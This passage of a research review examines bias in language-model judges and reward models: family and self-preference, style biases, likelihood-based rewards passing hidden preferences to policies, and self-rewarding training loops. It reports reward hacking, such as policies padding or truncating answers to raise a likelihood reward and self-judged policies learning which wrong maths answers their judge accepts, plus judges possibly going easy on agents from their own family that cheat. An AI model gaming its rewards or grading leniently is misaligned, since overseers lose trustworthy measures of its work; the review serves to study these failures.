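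| Same series (judges GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
| Older series (judges GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |

The effect was nearly as strong when a new Mistral model was trained on answers written by the judge's student. The score stayed around 20%, even though the new model never saw any text by the judge. Training on text from another model in the judge's family had much less effect, and with older judges the score almost disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in architecture and training data. But the older judges were also weaker, and a judge that often guesses gives both students win rates near 50%, which lowers the score regardless of the judge's preferences.

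A small text classifier trained on the students' answers identified the teacher 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so the students had clearly inherited something recognisable. But the teachers did about as well as chance when asked to pick out their own students' answers, so this bias does not seem to depend on the teachers recognising them.

The researchers tested which features mattered by having another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, format or wording. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge in this test. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. The three reductions add up to more than the original score, so the rewrites probably removed some of the same features. For Llama and Gemini, the score started at 18.8% and stayed above 14% after every rewrite.

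Paraphrasing did not reduce the bias in a separate test that compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones. GPT-4 made more errors in favour of its students, such as the early open chatbots Vicuna and Alpaca, than against them. The difference between the two error rates was 17.8 points before paraphrasing and 18.7 after. The test had no unrelated judge for comparison, so the 17.8 points may include preferences that all model judges share.

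The leakage score rose steadily with the share of the teacher's text in the training data. It was highest for the smallest students, which may pick up a teacher's formatting more easily than its knowledge. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on programming and writing.

These students learned from text written by the judge or its relatives, and no judge scored their answers during training. Li and colleagues also tested a method closer to a training reward. They fine-tuned Mistral on human-written conversations, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose the better of two answers to each prompt and trained the model on those choices with DPO. The score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning. With *in-context learning*, where the model saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt but wasn't trained on them, the score was −2.7%.

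Li and colleagues suggest that DPO causes less leakage because training on pairs reduces memorisation. But the two methods also gave the students different material. The fine-tuned students learned to reproduce the teacher's sentences, while the DPO students learned only which of two existing answers the teacher preferred. The 5.2% figure is therefore the better guide to training on a judge's verdicts. However, it comes from training on a fixed set of answers, whereas a policy under reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones for the judge to score.

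### Models from the same series

Awuni and colleagues measured family preference without training any students. Their judges came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 series, and none graded its own answers. For each of 194 prompts, each judge compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts in total. Besides the 7.6-point differences for Qwen and Yi, Gemma's answers received 8.4 points more support from the related judge than from the other three on average, and Llama's received 3.4 points more. Across all four families, the difference was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

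In 55.4% of cases the judge picked a different winner when the order of the answers was swapped, and the researchers counted these cases as ties. This cancels the effect of position but also hides any family preference in those pairs. Among pairs with a consistent verdict, the family preference was 21.1 points, but these pairs are not a representative sample because the Qwen judge contributed many more of them than the Gemma judge did.

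The result barely changed when the researchers controlled for each family's estimated ability, the length of the answers and the similarity of their style. Adding human verdicts on 248 pairs did not reduce the effect either, although the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled. The effect was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, but it fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge and to 3.9 on prompts from WildBench, one of the three sources.

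Much of the family effect overlapped with the judge's familiarity with the answer. In a regression with quality controls, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's log-odds of support by 0.299. When the researchers added each answer's likelihood under the judge model, their measure of familiarity, the family coefficient fell 61% to 0.116 but remained statistically significant. Between two otherwise equal answers, the one from the judge's relative would have a 57% chance of winning with a coefficient of 0.299 and a 53% chance with 0.116.

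Awuni and colleagues point out that this does not mean familiarity causes 61% of family preference. A common cause, such as shared training data, could make a relative's text more predictable to the judge and also make the judge more likely to prefer it. The remaining 0.116 is just as hard to interpret. The researchers computed likelihood from the first 400 characters of each answer, so part of the remainder could be due to familiarity with the rest.

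### Human ratings as the reference

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, took human ratings as their main measure of quality. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral series answered 596 prompts. Three trained people rated every answer on qualities such as completeness and faithfulness, and the same nine models rated the answers as judges. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts judge $j$'s rating of an answer from the average human rating $S$:

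$$\text{rating}_j = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_{F(j)}\,[\text{relative's answer}] + \eta_d + \epsilon$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its description applies and 0 otherwise. $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, $\beta_j$ measures how closely its ratings follow the human ones, and $\eta_d$ accounts for differences between the rated qualities. $\gamma_j$ is the judge's self-preference, and $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is how much judges in its family favor the family's other models. In a simplified example from the paper, $\beta$ is 0.8, $\gamma$ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives an unrelated model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65.

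The GPT and Claude judges, but not the Llama and Mistral judges, rated their relatives' answers higher than the human ratings justified. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed this family preference even though they gave almost no bonus to their own answers. The effects were small, with self-preference of around 0.02 for the more biased judges. But the average ratings mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bonus of that size can change a ranking.

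If the human ratings miss real differences in quality, the regression may count those differences as favouritism. The raters' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.28. The two weakest models also came from the Llama and Mistral series, where no family preference appeared. Spiliopoulou and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without these two models, and again with ratings by judges from other families in place of the human ratings. GPT and Claude judges still showed a family preference in both checks.

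### Small and reversed effects

Three of the judge models from Awuni and colleagues' panel gave a less regular result on another task. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to comment on stories. Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B compared the models' feedback from before and after training. None of the trained models had been optimised against these judges, because the rewards came from separate scoring models trained on human ratings.

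The table gives each judge's win rate for each family's feedback minus the other two judges' average win rate for that family, in percentage points.

| Judge | Gemma's feedback | Llama's feedback | Qwen's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +3.8 | −5.1 | +1.3 |
| Llama | −4.2 | +2.6 | +1.5 |
| Qwen | +0.4 | +2.4 | −2.8 |

The Gemma and Llama judges favoured their relatives, while the Qwen judge scored its own family lower than the other judges did. On average, family preference was only 1.2 points. The two largest differences involve unrelated models, with the Gemma and Llama judges giving low scores to each other's feedback. Judges with no family preference would still disagree about particular models, and some of those disagreements would look like family preference or its opposite. Stahl and colleagues report no intervals that would help distinguish such disagreements from a real family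 effect.

Low quality may also help explain Qwen's negative figure, since the untrained Qwen models ranked last on every set of stories. A judge that distinguishes good feedback from bad more sharply than other judges will give a weak family lower win rates, regardless of which families it prefers. The regression in *Play Favorites* accounts for this through $\beta_j$, but a simple difference between judges does not.

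*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a more factual question, whether an AI agent had cheated on a machine-learning task. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged 1,258 runs by seven agents, including both judges and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On agents from neither family, the Claude judge reported cheating 4.7 points less often than the GPT judge. The gap was 5.6 points on Claude agents and 2.2 on the GPT agent.

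The paper reports family effects of −0.8 and +2.5 points. The signs differ because both figures are changes in Claude's rate minus GPT's. Both point toward leniency for the judge's own family, although a harsher rival judge would produce the same numbers. Neither effect is statistically clear, as the 95% intervals run from −4.2 to 2.5 and from −0.1 to 4.9. The GPT figure also measures self-preference in the strict sense, since the only GPT agent was the judge model itself.

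This task left the judges little room for subjective preference, because Prasad and colleagues showed them each agent's score on hidden data, where a cheating solution usually does much worse. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. The small effects fit Li and colleagues' finding that questions with definite answers produce the least leakage.

### Reward models and the styles they favour

Many training runs use a *reward model* instead of a judge that writes verdicts. A reward model is a network trained on preference data to output a single score for an answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models.

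The researchers took 4,800 answers written by 24 models and computed how probable each answer was under ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen series. They subtracted from each value the median for the other language models in the group. A plain, predictable answer is probable under all the models, so the subtraction leaves what is distinctive about one model's style. They then calculated the rank correlation between this difference and the reward.

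The correlations were weak but statistically significant. For each reward model, they averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value, while chance would give about 0.01 with that many answers. Every reward model also had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of individual language models. In those cases, by the researchers' rough measure, style accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks answers.

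A reward model can reward or penalise the style of a language model it has no connection with, so the effect is broader than family preference. Fein and colleagues suspect that reward models learn these biases from preference data containing text by those language models. They also cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from relatives of their own base model slightly higher than other answers.

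### The size of the effect before training

The leakage score and Awuni and colleagues' difference are on different scales, but they can be compared by assuming that every judge adds $x$ points to its relative's win rate against an unrelated rival. In Li and colleagues' design, each judge has a student in the contest, so the two judges' verdicts differ by $2x$. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, the related judge adds $x$, while each of the other judges subtracts $x$ in the one contest out of three where the opponent is its own relative. The other judges therefore subtract $x/3$ on average, which makes the difference $4x/3$.

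On this assumption, the 6.7 points in the four-family panel correspond to a bonus of about 5 points. Li and colleagues' 8.9% for judges from the same series corresponds to at most 4.5 points, and their 23.6% for the judge's own students to at most 12. A typical bonus for a sibling is probably below 5 points, since Li and colleagues tested siblings only on a pair of teachers with a large score and the average in the story study was close to 1. A developer also can't assume that a given judge will always favour its family, since Qwen2.5 72B did so on general prompts but disfavoured its family on feedback about stories.

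Most of these comparisons set answers from a model in the judge's family against answers from an unrelated model. GRPO compares a policy's answers only with one another, so the judge's bias can affect training only if it favors some of those answers over others. In Awuni and colleagues' regression, raising an answer's likelihood advantage by one standard deviation raised its odds of support by about 15%, with family held fixed. That standard deviation comes from comparisons between different families, and one policy's answers to the same question probably differ less on this measure.

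## When the reward is the judge's own likelihood

A judge that grades answers may give some weight to familiarity, but nobody knows exactly how much. The formula for a reward based only on familiarity can be extended to include quality and an adjustable weight. Kim and Choi trained two small models using a judge's log-probability as the reward.

### The best policy under a familiarity bonus

Suppose answer $y$ has quality $q(y)$ and the judge adds a bonus of $b$ times $\ln p_J(y)$, where $p_J(y)$ is the probability it assigns to the text. If $\pi_0$ is the policy before training and the KL penalty has weight β, training tries to maximise

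$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[q(y) + b\ln p_J(y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\ln \pi(y) - \ln \pi_0(y)$ over the policy's answers, so everything fits under one average:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{q(y)/\beta}\,p_J(y)^{b/\beta}}\right]$$

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution in the denominator, rescaled to sum to 1. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore

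$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\; e^{q(y)/\beta}\; p_J(y)^{b/\beta}$$

The ratio $b/\beta$ sets how strongly the judge's likelihood affects the result. If the judge assigns one wording twice the probability of another, the more probable wording gets an extra reward of $b\ln 2$, or about $0.69b$, and the other must be better by that much to earn the same reward. The difference can be far larger for whole answers. If two 200-token answers differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token, their totals differ by 20, and the less probable answer needs a quality lead of $20b$. If the bonus used the average per token instead, the required lead would be only $0.1b$.

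Rewarding likelihood does not teach the policy to imitate the judge's full range of texts. Kim and Choi split the expected log-probability into two parts, which for a judge's probabilities over all possible texts are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln p_J(y)] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_J) - H(\pi)$$

The first term is largest when the policy matches the judge. The second raises the reward as the policy's entropy $H(\pi)$, a measure of how varied its answers are, falls. With no KL penalty and no differences in quality, the policy with the highest reward would always write the text to which the judge assigns the highest probability.

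### Three equally good phrasings

Suppose a policy can phrase an answer in three equally good ways, which it uses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Setting $b$ equal to β makes the formula multiply each starting probability by the judge's probability and rescale. One judge is identical to the starting policy. The other reverses the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The last column of the table uses the average of the two judges' log-probabilities as the bonus.

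| | Before training | Identical judge | Opposite judge | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phrasing | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Second phrasing | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Third phrasing | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| KL from the start, in nats | 0 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.0003 |
| Chance that two answers match | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The identical judge sharpens the policy because each probability is multiplied by itself. The opposite judge moves the policy further in KL divergence but leaves it using the three phrasings almost equally often, so a large KL divergence doesn't imply that the policy has become more repetitive. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures repetition as the probability that two independent samples coincide, which is shown in the last row. It notes that whether the best policy is more concentrated than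 human writing depends on the reward, the starting model and the human texts used for comparison.

These numbers are only an illustration, with the judges' preferences chosen to be exactly opposite. An unrelated judge might instead assign 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 to the three phrasings. Training against it would move the policy to about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, at a KL divergence of only 0.037. Averaging its log-scores with those of the identical judge would still raise the first phrasing to 0.63, because both judges favour it and averaging cancels only the preferences on which they differ.

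Another correction subtracts the starting policy's log-probability from the judge's. When all answers are equally good, the best policy is then proportional to $\pi_0^{\,1-b/\beta}\,p_J^{\,b/\beta}$. A judge identical to the starting policy gives every phrasing a bonus of zero and leaves the policy unchanged. With $b$ equal to β, the opposite judge moves the policy to that judge's probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The subtraction removes sharpening but does not correct for preferences that only the judge has.

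### A policy rewarded for its own confidence

In the example, the identical judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy. If the judge is the current policy instead, it changes with every update. Suppose each round of training reaches the best policy, which then becomes both the judge and the starting point for the next round. The probability of the first phrasing rises from 0.50 to 0.66, 0.87 and 0.98 over three rounds.

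*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) explains that such sharpening can improve a model's output without any outside information if the model's most likely responses are also its best.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested when that condition holds. One of their rewards was the policy's own average log-probability per token. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each. Its greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it started with, whether right or wrong.

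The result depended on whether the model's most confident samples were usually correct. Training on a problem where they were mostly wrong could still help on other problems. In six such runs, the model began to solve two unrelated problems where its confidence better predicted correctness.

In longer training on a large set of maths problems, the policies raised the reward without improving their answers. When He and colleagues rewarded the probability of the whole answer, the answers became too short, because each additional token lowers that probability. Averaging log-probabilities over the tokens removed that incentive, but the policy then padded its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict. A judge that favours familiar text could reward both short and repetitive answers, even if nobody intends length or repetition to count.

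### Passing on a preference for an animal

Kim and Choi tested whether using a judge's likelihood as the reward could do more than sharpen the policy, and in particular whether the policy would pick up a preference that its texts never mention. Earlier work had found such transfer, called *subliminal learning*, when one model trains on another's text. In Kim and Choi's experiment, the policy trains on its own text and receives only a score from the judge.

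The policies are Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Each writes lists of invented words or of numbers with two decimals. The judge starts as the same model as the policy, and the researchers give it a favourite animal, either through a prompt ("You love elephants") or by fine-tuning it on 400 preference items. The reward is the judge's total log-probability for the list. A rule blocks the animals' names and assigns the lowest score in the group to any list that breaks the format. Lists that follow this rule don't differ in quality, so the formula's quality term has almost no effect.

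Training uses GRPO for 80 steps, with groups of eight lists and β at 0.04. GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation within the group, so the effective $b$ is the reciprocal of that standard deviation. The standard deviation was 18.6 for Llama's number lists and 8.0 for Qwen's, so $b/\beta$ is roughly 1.3 for Llama and 3.1 for Qwen, not far from the 1 used in the three-phrasing example. These ratios are approximate because the standard deviation changes as the lists become more alike. Also, 80 steps may not be enough to reach the best policy.

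To measure the preference, the researchers use 40 test sentences that end in an animal's name. For a pair such as otter and beaver, the *preference margin* is the average log-probability of "otter" minus that of "beaver". In each pair of runs, one judge loves otters and the other beavers, and the transfer $S$ is half the difference between the two changes in margin:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Delta(\text{otter judge}) - \Delta(\text{beaver judge})\right]$$

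In one set of eight paired Llama runs, the margin fell by 0.096 under the otter judge and by 0.139 under the beaver judge. Policies trained under both judges moved toward "beaver", but those with the otter judge moved less, which gives $S = +0.0215$. An experimenter with only the otter runs would have concluded that the otter judge reduced the preference for otters.

The experiment covered 48 combinations, or cells, of two policies, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers excluded two cells because the untrained policy broke the format too often. They found transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning that about one in twenty such findings should be a false alarm. Another cell missed that threshold at 5.6%. All 18 effects were in the judge's direction, and six came from lists of numbers, which cannot contain any part of an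 animal's name.

The effect is small. It averages 0.035 in those 18 cells, which makes the ratio between the two names' probabilities $e^{2 \times 0.035} \approx 1.07$ times as large under one judge as under the other. If a policy could answer only with one of the two names and otherwise chose them equally often, the effect would raise one name's share from 50% to about 51.7%. The 0.035 average is somewhat inflated because it covers only cells where the effect was large enough to detect. The average over all 46 cells is about 0.016.

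Kim and Choi started with eight pairs of runs per cell and added more pairs in 35 of the cells. The additional runs alone gave a positive estimate in 27 of those 35 cells and met the paper's criterion for transfer in 11. Chance in the first runs is therefore unlikely to have produced the overall result, although many individual cells remain uncertain.

The best evidence that the judge's animal causes the effect comes from changing the reward. The researchers scored every list with both judges and split the score into the judges' average and half their difference. When they removed the difference and trained on the average alone, transfer fell from +0.073 to −0.034 in one cell and from +0.089 to +0.004 in another. The policies still moved almost as far, with KL divergences of 1.04 instead of 1.13 and 0.89 instead of 0.92. The difference between the judges therefore produced the preference,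 although it accounted for very little of the movement.

That remainder also persisted when the researchers subtracted the starting policy's log-probability, which they tried in only one cell. The policy moved only about a sixth as far, but transfer was still +0.043, and all eight pairs of runs moved in the judge's direction. As the formula predicts, the subtraction removed most of the sharpening and left a preference specific to the judge.

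### Four stages from score to answer

Kim and Choi divide the route from the judge's preference to the policy's answers into four stages: emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour. Any of these stages can fail.

*Emission*, meaning that the favourite animal changes how the judge scores the lists, occurred in 45 of the 46 cells. For invented words, the judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. For numbers, each animal made the judge favour larger or smaller values, but this was unrelated to the animals' real sizes. Most of this number preference remained when the prompt was "You hate" instead of "You love", so the judge was responding mostly to the animal's name and only partly to the attitude in the prompt. When both judges' prompts named both animals and differed only in which one the judge liked, emission fell to a fifth or less of its former size.

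*Absorption* means that the judge's favoured lists are ones that move the policy's own preference. All of a policy's outputs depend on the same weights, so making one list more probable also changes the otter–beaver margin a little. Call this side effect $k(c)$ for list $c$, and let $d(c)$ be half the difference between the advantages that the two judges' scores produce. With learning rate η, the first training step changes the transfer by about

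$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_c d(c)\,k(c)$$

The table shows the sum for four lists, using invented numbers. Judges X and Y each represent a comparison between an otter-loving judge and a beaver-loving judge built from the same model.

| List | Side effect $k$ | $d$ for judge X | $d$ for judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +0.1 | 0 |
| B | −3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
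| Sum of $d \times k$ | | 0.6 | 0 |

Both judges express the preference equally strongly, but only judge X expresses it on lists that affect the policy's preference. If judge X had favoured B over A, the policy would have moved toward beavers.

Absorption can be measured before training. For judges with a prompted animal, it correlated with the final transfer at 0.63 across 40 animal pairs, but it predicts single cases poorly. The cell with the highest absorption of all, 0.42, ended with a transfer of only 0.007.

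*Transfer* is the build-up of these small changes over 80 steps. Each policy soon writes different lists from its twin, and the lists that once carried the preference may disappear or start to have the opposite effect. Results from different random seeds in the same cell could differ by 0.1 or more, several times the average effect, so a single pair of runs is almost no evidence of whether a judge passes on its preference.

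*Behaviour* is a change in what the policy writes when asked for its favourite animal. The researchers sampled these answers in twelve cells. The share naming the judge's animal rose in two of them, by about 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points, but neither rise was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The margin can change without the answers changing because it is measured on a name in a fixed sentence, and the policy may use another form in its own answer, such as a plural or a lowercase word.

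Preferences about manner had somewhat more effect. In another twelve cells, the judge's prompt expressed a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, while the policy still wrote only lists. At the end of training, four cells showed transfer toward the judge's preference and two showed transfer in the opposite direction. The choices implied by the policy's probabilities moved toward the judge's preference in three cells, by at most one percentage point. Scores on meaningless lists thus changed the policy measurably, but the two reversals mean that a developer could not count on the direction of the change.

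### A judge from the other family

Kim and Choi then swapped the judges, so that a Qwen model scored the Llama policy and a Llama model scored the Qwen policy. They kept the animals, lists, seeds and training recipe the same. They also tested 8-billion-parameter judges from both families in eight cells where transfer had occurred with the policy's own model as judge.

| Judge | Mean transfer, 46 cells | Mean transfer, 8 selected cells |
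|---|---|---|
| The policy's own starting model, given an animal | +0.0161 | +0.041 |
| Other family, similar size | +0.0021 | – |
| Same family, 8 billion parameters | – | −0.007 |
| Other family, 8 billion parameters | – | +0.012 |

The 95% interval for the other family's judge in the 46 cells runs from −0.0010 to +0.0052, so there may have been no transfer. Over the same cells and seeds, transfer was 0.0100 higher with the own-model judge, with an interval from 0.0062 to 0.0138. This estimate gives more weight to cells with more precise results. With equal weights, and allowing for chance in the choice of cells, the difference is 0.0114 and the interval just includes zero.

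A shared developer and model series were not enough for transfer in this experiment. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model is a sibling of the Llama policy, and the large Qwen model is a sibling of the Qwen policy, but neither of these larger judges passed on its preference. The researchers had selected the eight cells for their strong transfer, so some decline was likely in any repetition, but the sibling's average was below zero and no better than the unrelated large judge's. Transfer appeared when the judge was the policy's own starting model or a fine-tuned version of it.

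Emission cannot explain the difference, since the exchanged judges' scores reflected their favourite animal about as strongly as before, but on different lists, as with judge Y in the table. The researchers compared how each judge's favourite animal changed its scores for the same lists, and found a correlation of at most 0.12 between the policy's own judge and any other judge. The remaining similarity came mainly from spelling, because every judge favours strings with letters from its animal's name, a shared cue that lists of numbers lack.

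The other family's judge still influenced the policy, even though transfer was weak. In the cells where the paper reports this comparison, prompted judges from the other family moved the policy 1.3 to 2 times as far from its starting point in KL divergence as its own model did, except in one cell where the ratio was 4.9. With fine-tuned judges the ratio was between 0.6 and 1.2, so an unrelated judge does not always move a policy further. In both groups, transfer was much weaker under the other family's judge, falling from +0.013 to +0.002 with prompted judges and from +0.014 to +0.003 with fine-tuned ones.

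Kim and Choi attribute the greater distance to the lower likelihood that the other family's judge initially gives the policy's lists, which leaves the reward more room to rise. In the three-phrasing example with $b$ set to 1, the reward also rises more under the opposite judge. Its average goes from −1.03 to −0.91 under the identical judge and from −1.30 to −1.17 under the opposite one. These are gains of 0.12 and 0.14, and the larger gain comes with the larger KL divergence. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) derives the general result that the KL divergence of the best policy from its starting point cannot exceed the gain in average reward divided by β.

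A policy can move far and still pick up little of the judge's preference, because KL divergence measures every change in the policy's probabilities, while transfer measures only changes in the preference between two animals. In one cell, the models' weights show this. When the judge was the policy's own model, runs with different seeds tended to shift in a common direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.14. When the judge came from the other family, each policy still changed, but the average similarity was −0.005, so the judge's animal did not push the runs in a common direction.

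The part of the reward unrelated to animals changed little when the judge came from another family. In the Llama runs examined with invented words, the own-model judge's scores correlated with the policy's log-probabilities at 0.98 to 1.00, so training with them was almost pure sharpening. For the other family's judge, the correlation was still 0.90 to 0.95. The two families rated largely the same lists as typical, unlike the opposite judges in the three-phrasing example. Switching to the other family's judge removed most of the hidden preference but left a strong incentive to write typical text. The two families may agree less on ordinary prose, which leaves more room for differences in style than a list of invented syllables.

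### What may not carry over to verdicts

The reward in this experiment was the probability each judge assigned to the text, not an evaluation of its quality. This probability is a precise number that differs between almost any two lists. When a judge gives a verdict on quality instead, familiarity can influence the verdict, but probably with a much smaller weight $b$.

Coarse scores could also erase a signal this weak. The judges' favourite animal accounted for only 0.4% to 4% of their total effect on the scores. Kim and Choi found that transfer survived when they replaced the eight scores in a group with fixed ranks, so the order of the scores matters but the exact distances between them don't. A true/false verdict leaves most of the eight answers tied, with no order among them. Whole-number ratings would hide a small preference except where it changes an answer's rating. Wang's reward,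 which is the judge's raw score for "Yes" minus its raw score for "No", would keep the small differences.

An earlier experiment used choices between answers instead of continuous rewards, but derived those choices from the judge's log-probabilities rather than ordinary verdicts. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen2.5-7B write five number sequences per prompt and another copy act as the judge. They computed each sequence's log-probability under the judge twice, once with a prompt that made the judge love an animal and once with a neutral prompt. The sequence whose log-probability rose most under the animal prompt became the preferred answer, and the one with the smallest increase became the rejected answer. After training on these pairs, the policy's preference for the animal rose relative to a control, and it fell when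 the researchers swapped the labels. Results differed considerably between animals.

Subtracting the neutral score removes nearly everything the judge would normally respond to and leaves almost only the planted preference. In Kim and Choi's design, the same subtraction would have removed 96% to 99.6% of the judges' effect. A real judge's choices would also reflect quality, length and format. Magistrali and colleagues did only preliminary work on judges that state their choice in text, and they left judges with a different architecture to later work.

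Hidden preferences do not transfer reliably even when a policy learns directly from another model's text, which contains far more information than a score. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a teacher model prompted to have a favourite passed that preference on to a meaningful degree in only one of the four models tested.

On real tasks, the quality term $q$ also matters again. For a maths problem or a request for advice, differences in $q$ may be much larger than the familiarity bonus, and the policy will then favour quality wherever the judge can detect it. Familiarity matters most among answers that the judge scores as equally good. If the judge cannot distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one, the bonus can determine which of the two the policy learns to give.

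## A model trained on its own verdicts

Some training methods use a single model as both policy and judge, so the two are as closely related as possible. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. After initial fine-tuning on example data, the model went through two rounds in which it wrote several answers to each prompt, graded them, and was trained with DPO on pairs of better and worse answers. The final model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the researchers report that it also became a better judge. A GPT-4 model decides the comparisons on that leaderboard, so the improvement there reflects an outside judge's preferences and was not checked against an answer key.

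Other work from 2024 found that a model's grades for its own writing can rise while the writing gets no better. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds, using feedback and scores from a second instance of GPT-3.5. The judge's scores rose and stayed high, while human ratings fell in the last round. A third instance, which saw each essay without the preceding conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation therefore seems to have come more from the conversation the first two instances shared than from a general preference for GPT-3.5's prose. By contrast, *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found that self-grading models across six families favoured text in their own style, and that their revisions could become more fluent without becoming better translations.

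Researchers disagree about whether self-grading works for reasoning. According to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics. *RLSR* (2025) argues that models can learn complex reasoning from their own verdicts because checking a solution is easier than finding one. It lists as an open problem *reward hacking*, where a policy raises its reward without doing the task better. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a proposed remedy, which is to train the judge along with the policy, because a judge that stops improving makes such hacking more likely. In July 2026, Zhou tested self-grading on maths problems, hiding the answer key from the model both when it solved problems and when it graded them.

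### A closed loop with a hidden answer key

Zhou's main policy is Qwen3-4B, and the judge is the same model. Each round uses 128 training questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The policy writes four answers to every question. Without a reference solution, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 and accepts those scoring at least 0.5. DPO then trains the policy on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer to the same question. A question whose four answers all get the same verdict produces no pairs. Zhou uses the answer key only for an audit, which checks the policy's final numerical answers on 1,319 separate test questions.

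The share of answers the judge accepted, averaged over three runs, rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while the share that were correct stayed near 0.20. The *judge–truth gap*, the first share minus the second, grew from about 0.51 to 0.74.

On the test questions, the untrained policy was right about 21% of the time, and the judge accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers. Wrong answers therefore made up about 72% of everything the judge accepted, and almost everything it rejected was wrong too. If the rates were similar on the training questions, most training pairs compared one wrong answer with another. Training on them taught the policy which kinds of wrong answer the judge accepts.

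The judge also became almost useless as a filter. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures a judge's usefulness by its *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. On Zhou's figures, if a developer had sampled from the untrained policy until the judge accepted an answer, that answer would have been correct about 28% of the time, a gain of 7 points. After training, the gain was at most about 1 point.

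An accuracy of 20% is very low for a model that solves 93% of these problems when it can work through them. Zhou turned off the policy's reasoning mode and required a structured reply with two fields, the final answer and then the working. If the model fills them in that order, it answers before doing any working. The prompt told the judge to solve the problem independently, but its reply also listed the score first and the explanation last. The policy therefore had to guess, and the judge had little chance to calculate before scoring. Wang also saw acceptance rise while accuracy stayed flat, using GRPO and ordinary written solutions, so the pattern isn't confined to these conditions.

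### How wide the gap can get

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge–truth gap is then

$$\underbrace{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}_{\text{accepted}} - a \;=\; (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \;\le\; 1-a$$

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, where it equals $1-a$, with $a$ the policy's accuracy. That maximum is 5 points for a policy that is right 95% of the time and 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time. Zhou's policy ended with a gap of 74 points, or 92% of the maximum.

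Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but no experiment could violate it, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. The bound shows where the damage can be large, but it doesn't predict that the gap will grow to reach it. In Zhou's runs, the gap did grow most of the way to the bound for self-judging Qwen3 policies from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. On a smaller audit of 128 questions, their final gaps were between 0.53 and 0.64.

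As a control, Zhou repeated the loop but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The judge's acceptance no longer inflated, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO alone. But even with correct rewards, accuracy did not improve in such a short run, so the flat accuracy in the main experiment is weak evidence that self-judging prevented learning.

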